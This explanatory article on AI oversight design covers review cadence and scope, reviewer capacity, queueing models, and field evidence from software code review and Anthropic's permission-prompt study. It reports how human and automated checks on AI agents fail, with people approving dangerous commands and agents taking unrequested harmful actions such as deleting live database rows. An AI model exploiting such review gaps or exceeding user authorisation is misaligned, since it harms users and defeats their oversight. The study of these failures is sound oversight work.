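# When and How Much Humans Review AI Outputs: Review Cadence and Review Scope in Oversight Design

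## What are review cadence and review scope?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Somebody has to assign them this work. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

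Writers disagree about how broadly to define "oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use it for governance and for review after the event, and call operational measures before or during use "control". They don't keep the two fully separate, because they also count live monitoring by a person as "active oversight". A broader definition that covers both is more useful for comparing designs, because an organisation usually has to divide one pool of staff among all of these activities.

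Review is the part of oversight in which a person looks at outputs. An output is one unit of what an AI system produces, such as a decision, a message, a command or a code change. Two choices describe most review arrangements. **Review cadence** is how often people review outputs and when they do so relative to the outputs taking effect. **Review scope** is whether they review all outputs, a sample, or exceptions.

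### A benefits office with 2,000 decisions a day

In an illustrative example, a benefits office uses an AI system to draft 2,000 decisions a day on people's claims. Of these, 1%, or 20 a day, are seriously wrong. For example, the system refuses someone who qualifies or stops a payment because it misread a payslip. A careful review takes six minutes, in which the reviewer opens the file, checks the evidence against the rule and reads the letter.

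The office has five reviewers with six working hours each, or 30 hours in total, which is enough for 300 careful reviews. This is the office's **reviewer capacity**, the reviewing time available in a period at the depth the task needs. **Coverage** is the share of all outputs that a person reviewed, here 300 out of 2,000, or 15%.

Nothing in these figures settles when the five reviewers do their reading, or which 300 decisions they read.

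### The two axes

Cadence has three settings:

- **Real-time review**: a person reviews each output as the system produces it, or watches the system while it runs.
- **Time-buffered review**: the organisation holds outputs for a planned delay, and people review them before they take effect.
- **After-the-fact review**: people review outputs that have already taken effect.

The moment an output takes effect separates the last two. For the benefits office, that is probably when the letter goes out or the payment changes. For a code change, it might be when the change reaches users. An organisation has to decide when this moment occurs before it can say which kind of review it has.

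Scope also has three settings. Reviewers can check all outputs, a sample, or only **exceptions**, which are outputs that a rule, a score or the AI system itself flags for human review. A review of a purely random sample is a **random audit**, and the office can generalise its result to the decisions nobody read. The **escalation threshold** is the level of risk or uncertainty above which an output becomes an exception.

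Both axes appear in the literature, though seldom together. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes oversight in terms of what, when and who, and places human involvement at design, at run time and in hindsight. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg addressed both when people review and how much they review in a talk at a 2025 research seminar, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. She distinguished run-time activities from inspection-time activities, and monitoring every output from monitoring selected samples. She added that a review may be compulsory in every case or may start only when an affected person asks for it.

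Crossing the two axes gives nine positions.

| | All outputs | A sample | Exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Driving: a driver confirms every lane change the car proposes | Warehousing: an operator looks in on a few robots at a time through camera feeds | Driverless fleets: vehicles pass critical situations to a remote overseer |
| **Time-buffered** | Public administration: an office releases the day's decisions only after staff have read the whole batch | Insurance: staff read 50 of 1,000 renewal letters before the post goes out, and hold them all if they find a serious error | Banking: the bank holds payments with a high fraud score until an analyst clears them |
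| **After the fact** | Radiology: a senior doctor rereads each morning every scan that the AI system cleared overnight | Software: an engineer reads part of an AI agent's logged actions in a weekly audit | Lending: a rule sends every refusal that an applicant contests to a human reviewer |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses the lane changes, warehouse robots, batch release and weekly audits as examples but does not sort them by scope. The remote overseer comes from a working group on autonomous driving in Langer and colleagues. In that group's scenario, nobody watches the fleet continuously, and the vehicle makes time-critical decisions. Manheim and Homewood list appeal to a human among after-the-fact remedies. The remaining cells are simply illustrations.

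Two of the nine positions seem rare. The first is after-the-fact review of everything, which requires people to read every output but stops none of them. It makes sense mainly where outputs cannot wait, are few, and leave time to repair a mistake. Overnight scans come close to meeting those conditions. The second is real-time review of a sample. A supervisor who checks one live output in seven protects only the people affected by that one. If the aim is to learn the error rate, reviewing the same share the next day works as well, and nobody has to keep pace with the machine. Time-buffered sampling probably gets less use than it deserves, but the delay is worthwhile only if managers are willing to hold a whole batch because of a few bad letters.

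A position in the table does not show how many errors survive. This also depends on two rates. The **catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they stop or correct. **Flagging recall** is the share of all wrong outputs that are flagged as exceptions. Suppose the benefits office spends its 300 reviews on exceptions, and 12 of the day's 20 wrong decisions are among them. Flagging recall is 60%. If the reviewers correct 9 of those 12, the catch rate is 75%, and 11 wrong decisions still go out. Coverage is 15%, and would be the same if the exceptions contained no wrong decisions.

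The third term is **nominal review**, which means a review that is recorded as done but could not have caught an error, such as when a reviewer clicks "approve" without opening the file. Nominal reviews can make coverage look like 100% on a dashboard.

### Why "in the loop" settles neither axis

Most discussions of oversight use another vocabulary, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), offers a typical version, with four levels:

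- **Human support**: the AI system recommends an action and the human decides.
- **In the loop**: the system acts but requires human approval.
- **On the loop**: the system acts autonomously, but a human can intervene.
- **Out of the loop**: the system operates with full autonomy.

The Centre also classified vendors of financial AI by the most advanced level their products enable. The shares were 21% for human support, 29% for in the loop, 26% for on the loop and 24% for full autonomy.

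All four definitions specify who decides, who must approve, and who may interrupt, but not when review happens or what share of outputs it covers. A bank that buys an "on the loop" product could have an analyst watch transactions live, hold them for an hour, or read the log on Friday. The analyst could look at every transaction, one in a hundred, or only those above some score. All of these arrangements fit the label, but they would let through very different numbers of errors. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the vendor percentages about who holds formal authority, but almost nothing about how much output anyone reads.

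"In the loop" is more specific about when review happens. If every output needs approval before it takes effect, review can't happen only afterward. But the approval may come within seconds or after a day's hold, and it doesn't show that the approver read anything. In the benefits office, one click could release a batch of 2,000 decisions when the person clicking has opened only 300 of them.

Some writers have packed a little scope or timing into the words, and they have not packed in the same things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the human on the loop when that person monitors and intervenes on exceptions, which turns a term about authority into one about scope as well. It adds "over the loop" for setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, show how much variety the phrase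 "in the loop" covers. They borrow from the theory of computation and separate three set-ups:

- In **trivial monitoring** the human can only let the process finish or stop it, as when a route planner presents one route to accept or reject.
- In **endpoint action** the human supplies the final step, for instance by choosing among several routes.
- In **involved interaction** machine and human pass the work back and forth many times.

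Chiodo and colleagues classify trivial monitoring as human *on* the loop. Baum and Laux classify a mandatory sign-off as human *in* the loop, even if the only options are yes and no. A driver who has to tap "accept" on a suggested route is therefore on the loop by the first classification and in the loop by the second. A specification that requires only a "human in the loop" leaves most of the design undecided.

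### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux want to replace the spatial metaphor with a causal one, based on what would happen if the human did nothing. A human is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces its decision by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it.

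With an **approval gate**, no output takes effect until a person approves it, whereas with a **veto**, an output takes effect unless a person stops it.

The distinction is much older than current AI. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, running from full human control to full machine autonomy. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extended the idea by letting designers set separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ranked levels also entered engineering practice, for instance in *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. At level 5 of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before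 it acts. Baum and Laux object that the scale "crosses silently" a change in kind between these two levels, because the human stops being necessary.

In aviation, the pair are called *management by consent* and *management by exception*. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to agree. Under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot intervenes. The latter is easy to confuse with exception-only review, which concerns scope. In management by exception, the exception is the pilot's intervention, and the pilot may still be responsible for watching everything. In exception-only review, a rule or score determines in advance which outputs the person sees. An office can use either or both.

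The choice between an approval gate and a veto matters most when reviewers run out of time. Suppose the benefits office holds each day's decisions until five o'clock and its reviewers get through 300. Under a veto, the other 1,700 go out unread, while under an approval gate they stay in the queue and claimants wait. The cadence, scope and staff are the same in both cases, so a full description of a review design should include what happens to unreviewed outputs as well as the design's position in the table.

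### Acting before the output takes effect

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role into three modes by timing. In the *synchronous* mode, a person monitors operations live and can intervene at once. In the *asynchronous* mode, a person reviews daily logs or audits the system weekly, and the intervention changes how the system behaves from then on, perhaps through new parameters or retraining. In the *anticipatory* mode, a person sets limits before the system operates and does not watch it run.

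Baum and Laux classify time-buffered review as synchronous rather than asynchronous, even though the reviewer may look hours later. Their criterion is whether a person can act before the individual output takes effect, however much time has passed. If an office releases decisions only after batch review, they call the arrangement "synchronous with latency". A reviewer can still stop a benefit refusal that has been held for six hours, but may be too late to stop an outgoing payment after six seconds.

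This test correctly separates review that can prevent an error from review that cannot, but it does not distinguish real-time from time-buffered review, since both can stop an output. A planned delay lets reviewers choose their own pace and compare similar cases, but it also makes the recipient wait. These practical differences seem reason enough to treat the two as separate cadences.

In many offices, people also use asynchronous review to correct individual past decisions, which Manheim and Homewood count among the remedies. Baum and Laux, however, say that this kind of review affects future behaviour and cannot change a decision already made. The benefits office can reinstate a payment it wrongly stopped and send the arrears, but it cannot undo the three weeks in which the claimant could not pay rent. After-the-fact review is therefore more useful where harm accumulates slowly and money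 can repair it.

The table leaves out the anticipatory mode because nobody reviews an output in that mode. Baum and Laux illustrate it with a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for a person to correct it live. A person can still adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand. Such limits count as more than ordinary design only if they target a live process in a specific deployment and people can revise them based on how the system behaves. An escalation threshold can work this way. Someone at the benefits office sets it in advance, which determines which decisions the reviewers will see.

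One system can need several labels. The same car may require confirmation for a lane change, choose its route by default while letting the driver override it, and brake without letting the driver intervene. Classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Manheim and Homewood make this point about a production line with a human inspector at the end, which one can describe as an automated process plus a separate check or as a single system with a human in it. The choice of description doesn't change the physical work, but it might change the paperwork and the responsibilities. It is probably safest to set review cadence and scope separately for each kind of output, such as lane changes, routes and braking commands.

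Baum and Laux add a second dimension, how the reviewer thinks. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person could form the same judgment by independent means, like a judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the judgment depends on the system's own representations. Their example is an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has, over months, come to follow the warning system's model. A benefits reviewer who reads the AI system's summary instead of the claimant's documents is moving toward a hybrid arrangement, and if the system misreads a payslip, the summary will still look fine. A person can therefore be in the right causal position at the right time and still be a poor check. On this account, someone who approves every decision without genuine judgment is in the loop but not an overseer.

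### Review in layers

A single reviewer, at a single point, cannot see every kind of failure. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, and illustrate them from medicine:

- **Real-time oversight** halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm occurs. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many tasks and changes the system or the organisation around it. A designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and eventually retrains it.
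- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

The case for the second layer is strongest when no single output looks wrong. Langer and colleagues report a working group on hiring platforms that separated individual risks from aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. If the benefits system refuses slightly too many claims from one district, each refusal may be defensible on its own. A reviewer with six minutes and one file cannot see the pattern, but an analyst with three months of decisions might. Information also has to pass between the layers, so that a frontline overseer who finds a risk they cannot fix can raise it with the people who can change the system.

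These layers mainly separate roles and powers of intervention, and they do not correspond closely to cadence. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight, too, as monitoring "in real-time", although their compliance officer works from patient reports, which arrive after care has begun. Their template for documenting oversight does have a field for how often monitoring occurs in each layer, with continuous, scheduled and conditional as options. Its monitoring entry has no line for the share of outputs that a person reads, so an organisation using the template would need to add one.

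For the benefits office, the layers mean that staff must review today's letters, study past decisions for patterns, and check that the office meets its legal duties. Unless the office hires more people, all three tasks must fit into the same 30 hours.

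## How many outputs can reviewers check properly?

A team can review properly only as long as the incoming work fits into its hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C is reviewer capacity. At the benefits office, V is 2,000 decisions a day and L is six minutes. Full review would take 200 hours a day, and the office has 30. It would need 34 reviewers instead of five.

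Managers can still tell the five reviewers to check everything. Each decision then gets 54 seconds.

Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers check less thoroughly when they have less time per item. Naito cites research on examiners who were given fewer hours per application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

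Overload is also hard to detect from inside an organization. If each of V outputs has a probability p of being wrong, and reviewers detect an error with probability d, then on average they catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). Managers learn only about the errors that reviewers catch. A benefits office that catches 4 of its 20 daily errors will therefore look more accurate in its own records than one that catches 9 of 20.

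A more accurate AI system doesn't by itself increase the number of outputs reviewers can check. Halving the error rate to 10 wrong decisions a day would reduce harm, but a full review would still take 200 hours, because a reviewer has to read a correct file to find out that it is correct. Hiring helps, but Naito shows that it only delays overload if the load grows at a compound rate. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito's argument is meant for places where anyone can submit work, and where load can therefore jump quickly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A benefits office probably faces slower growth, since its volume depends on how many people claim.

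Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. Its accounting is hard to dispute, but L is difficult to determine because someone has to decide what depth a task requires.

### What 54 seconds can find

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, offer a simple curve for the chance that an error is still there after r units of review time:

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the chance of an error before anyone looks, and p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer reads, perhaps because the evidence isn't in the file. The reviewer's skill at checking, κ, determines how fast the chance falls from p0 to p∞. The reviewer finds fewer errors with each additional minute.

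The benefits reviewers caught 75% of errors at six minutes. If the floor is zero, every three minutes of reading halves the errors that remain, so a 54-second review finds about 19% of all errors.

On this curve, reviewers would catch more errors by skimming every decision than by reading a random sample carefully. Reading all 2,000 decisions for 54 seconds each would catch nearly 4 of the 20 errors. Reading a random 300 for six minutes each would catch about 2, because the sample would contain only about 3 errors.

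The result depends on the first second of review being the most productive, which seems wrong for file work. A reviewer has to open the file and find the payslip before checking can start. If that takes a minute, a 54-second review finds nothing, and the office's 2,000 daily reviews are reviews in name only. So before spreading reviewers thinly, an organisation should find out how long they need before they could notice a mistake. Neither option catches as many errors as the 9 the office caught by using its 300 reviews on exceptions, although that figure depends on the flagging being reasonably good.

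### Errors that come back

Missed errors can also use up reviewer capacity later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, tasks arrive at random and wait for one team. A reviewer spends time r on an AI draft. With probability p(r), an error escapes and returns as a complaint, correction or appeal, and the same team spends a further time R on it. The average human time per task is r + p(r) × (average R). AI drafting reduces the team's workload only if this total is less than the time the task would take by hand, however fast the AI system writes the draft.

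The average wait before anyone starts on a task follows from a standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

- ρ is the load, meaning the share of the team's capacity that arriving work uses up.
- c² measures how much task times vary around their average. It is zero if every task takes equally long.
- m/C is the average time the team needs for one task.

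The first factor explains why queues get worse so suddenly. It is 1 at 50% load, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, and at 100% the average wait has no limit. Work arrives unevenly, and a team can't save idle time from quiet periods to use in busy ones. Near full load, it has almost no slack to clear a burst of work, so the next burst arrives before it has finished the last one.

Suppose the benefits office sends its five reviewers 240 exceptions a day, and each review takes exactly six minutes. That fills 24 of their 30 hours, so the load is 80%, and the formula gives an average wait of 2.4 minutes.

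Missed errors can also create rework. In the earlier example, reviewers missed 3 wrong decisions among 300 exceptions, or 1% of what they read. If each miss returns as an appeal that takes two hours, the average time per exception rises from 6 minutes to 7.2, and load rises from 80% to 96%. Variation also rises, with c² going from 0 to 2.75, because 1% of exceptions now take 21 times as long as the other 99%, which still take six minutes. The average wait becomes 65 minutes, 27 times what it was.

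The 65 minutes is only a rough estimate, because the formula treats the five reviewers as one pooled reviewer and assumes the queue has had time to settle. The example is also optimistic because it leaves out the 8 wrong decisions a day that nobody flagged. If those also came back as appeals, they would add 16 hours of work a day and the backlog would never stop growing.

If another department handles the appeals, none of this appears in the reviewers' own figures. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI then looks cheaper than it is, because the organisation has moved work rather than reduced it.

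They illustrate the same effect with numbers they assumed rather than measured. Doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts come back as rework, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, and at that rate the manual team is already close to its limit.

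### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Up to this point every review has had a fixed length. Bartolucci and Vivo then let the reviewer glance at a draft, estimate the chance π that it contains an error, and decide how long to read. A unit of reading time costs θ, which stands for the delay it causes to everything else in the queue. An error that escapes costs K. The reviewer chooses r to make θr + Kπe^(−κr) as small as possible, and the solution has two parts:

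- If π is below θ/(κK), don't review the draft at all.
- If π is above it, read for (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ).

When the queue grows, the threshold θ rises, so more drafts pass unread and the rest get shorter reviews.

With the benefits office's numbers, suppose a missed error is as bad as two hours of delay, and each minute of reading adds one minute of delay. The reviewer then skips any decision with less than a 3.6% chance of being wrong and spends 7.4 minutes on one with a 20% chance. If congestion doubles the delay each minute of reading adds, the cut-off rises to 7.2% and the reviewer spends 4.4 minutes on the 20% case.

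In the model, the queue determines the threshold θ, so the team's habits and its backlog affect each other. When risky drafts are more common than in the normal mix, the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329, and reviewers let through drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of containing an error. Bartolucci and Vivo add that congestion need not raise the threshold, because shorter reviews also create more rework and the two effects interact.

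This model assumes that reviewers are diligent and alert, so loss of attention over long sessions is an additional problem. Whether the behaviour is acceptable depends on what K includes. If the office counts only its own two hours of rework, and not the claimant's three weeks without rent money, its reviewers will skip far too many checks while acting sensibly by the office's accounts. Managers who dislike the result can raise K, add capacity, or at least write down how escalation should respond to a backlog, so that individual reviewers don't have to decide under pressure. Where outsiders can learn the threshold, as in fraud detection, they can aim just below it, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some of the checks random.

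### A company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

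The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume rose even more because more people were also writing code, and review did not keep up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
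| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The doubled load per reviewer probably understates the change, since the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Reviewers kept doing careful work. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. By rough arithmetic from the table, the total number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. As the capacity inequality would suggest, the amount of careful review stayed tied to the number of reviewers, and nearly all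 the extra pull requests were either approved silently or not reviewed by a human.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. But it seems unlikely that reviewers found twice as many changes that needed no comment just when they had twice as many to read.

The waiting times also fit the queueing explanation. He and colleagues measured how long the slowest tenth of pull requests took, at a minimum, from first commit to merge or close. This threshold rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell in 2026. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and later stayed around 73, above the roughly 63 hours from before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed the queue for human review, some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

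### What flat reverts can and can't show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They would probably have risen if thinner review had let a lot of bad code through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, a bug fix by the same author in the same repository was 5.3 percentage points more likely after an AI-labelled change than after other changes. A new feature was also 4.8 points more likely, so these authors were mostly busier. The remaining difference of 0.3 points is indistinguishable from zero, as is the 0.6-point difference at two weeks.

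This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is also compatible with the more hopeful possibility that the automated reviewers caught much of what the humans used to catch.

However, this is weak evidence that review could safely shrink. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. The follow-up test counts only fixes by the original author within 14 days, so it misses colleagues' fixes, later fixes, security holes, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes also increased more than pull requests in general, which could mean that more faults were getting through. At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that adoption multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether those fixes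 repaired old faults or new ones.

He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The review figures are also company-wide trends at a single firm with unlimited AI budgets, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from volume and how much from a deliberate decision to automate.

### What reviewers say

A larger company shows the same strain from the reviewers' side. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Asked to compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding:

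- 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said easier.
- 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% less often.
- 42% felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13% less often.
- 60% met oversized pull requests more often, and 13% less often.

56% also agreed that review drains them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. Most of these comparisons rest on roughly 240 to 320 answers each, and only 9% of the invited developers responded. Those who feel overloaded may have been more eager to respond, or too busy to. The gaps are wide enough that their direction is probably right.

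The answers also suggest that reviewers ration their attention roughly as Bartolucci and Vivo predict. To cope with the load, 57% had become more selective about which parts of a pull request they looked at, and 36% judged its risk before deciding how much attention to give it. One interviewee said, "My threshold for reviewing a PR now is higher because the volume has increased." That developer was waiting for changes to be ready to merge, so the threshold was more about readiness than risk, but the effect on the queue is similar.

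Most users of AI review tools thought the tools made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that people use the tools because they are overloaded, rather than the tools causing the overload.

The remedies that respondents rated most helpful reduce L. Among changes to workflow and organisation, 27% put self-review by the author before submission in their top two, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes catches more errors. For the benefits office, the equivalent would be an AI system that attaches the payslip and the relevant rule to each draft. If that cut a careful review from six minutes to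 four, the same five people could do 450 a day instead of 300.

### How much organisations say they review

Few figures are available on review coverage outside software. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said employees review all of its output before use. A similar share said employees check 20% or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely to report full review. The answers date from July 2024, before AI agents were common, so they are probably a poor guide to current practice.

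A newer poll, ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), also asked about cadence. Its more than 3,400 respondents work in IT audit, security, governance and related fields, the professions ISACA represents. 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterward, and 11% said humans step in only when alerted. Another 20% didn't know how their organisation oversees AI decisions, which is striking given their jobs.

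The two surveys don't form a trend, because McKinsey asked what share of content people check and ISACA asked which arrangement applies to actions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a later McKinsey survey, which asks whether organisations have determined how and when outputs need a human in the loop. That measures whether a policy exists, but an organisation can have a policy and still read very little of the output. Resume Now, a commercial careers site, surveyed over 1,000 employed US adults for its *AI Oversight Gap*, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it.

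These figures are all self-reported, and none of the surveys measured how long reviews took, so some of the reported reviews may have been nominal. Managers who believe their staff review everything can check whether this is feasible by multiplying the number of outputs per day by the time a proper review takes, then comparing the total with the hours reviewers have.

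## Does real-time review of everything catch errors?

An organisation with enough reviewing hours can check every output in real time, but it may still miss many errors. In this kind of review, a person either approves each output before it takes effect or watches a running system and can stop it. Both approvers and watchers need good judgement, but a watcher also has to notice, unprompted and in time, that something has gone wrong.

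### One dangerous command, 1,053 people

The most detailed evidence on approval concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the developer for permission before individual actions. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action instead and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes.

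The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

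The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

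| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

A company that used both the check and human approval would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 using the check alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. People stopped 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the commands the check misses are also hard for people to spot.

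### Prompts in ordinary use

Anthropic's records of real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. The company takes the difference as a sign that people read plans and click through prompts. That is plausible, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all were harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they spotted a danger.

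Many users have also stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In an organisation that thinks its developers approve every action, they may therefore be approving far fewer.

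Anthropic looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

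This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Developers chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of only the sessions that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm across all sessions.

### How far the 13.6% carries

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a ruined database would not have affected them. That probably lowered their catch rate, although knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between testers, unless the timing of the dangerous command was randomized across them.

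The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, cites another Anthropic benchmark, on which the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of real traffic but missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test using deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated permission systems failed to catch some actions that exceeded what the user had authorised.

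Commenting on the study on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automated check. He also wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

These objections probably don't explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but they do suggest that the lower figure applies only to people who answer frequent prompts while trying to get something else done. People do much better when their task is to look for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, they caught about two-thirds of the threats,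 presumably because they expected them, whereas Anthropic's testers had no particular reason to.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

Expectation matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are looking for them. In the founding 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see, but people who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to need more convincing before they report a find.

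Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. The effect is also hard to fix. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It used bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms.

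A newer explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. If so, telling reviewers to spend longer on each output may not help much, because extra time doesn't bring their attention back.

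Errors in the benefits office are about as rare as the targets in Wolfe's hardest condition, at 1%. If the office hired all 34 reviewers it would need to read every decision carefully, each would read about 294 files in a five-day week, of which about three would contain serious errors. Reading a file differs from searching a picture, so the laboratory miss rates don't transfer directly. But a reviewer who has just passed 90 correct decisions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

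This also means that a more accurate AI system can make its reviewers less effective. Total harm may still fall. If the system's errors drop from 20 a day to 10 and the catch rate drops from 75% to 60%, missed errors fall from 5 a day to 4. That is a reduction of only a fifth, even though the system makes half as many errors, so managers who assume the catch rate is still 75% will overestimate the gain.

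### Agreeing with the machine

The searchers in Wolfe's experiments had no suggested answer, but people who review AI output usually see the system's answer first. This can lead to **automation bias**, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself.

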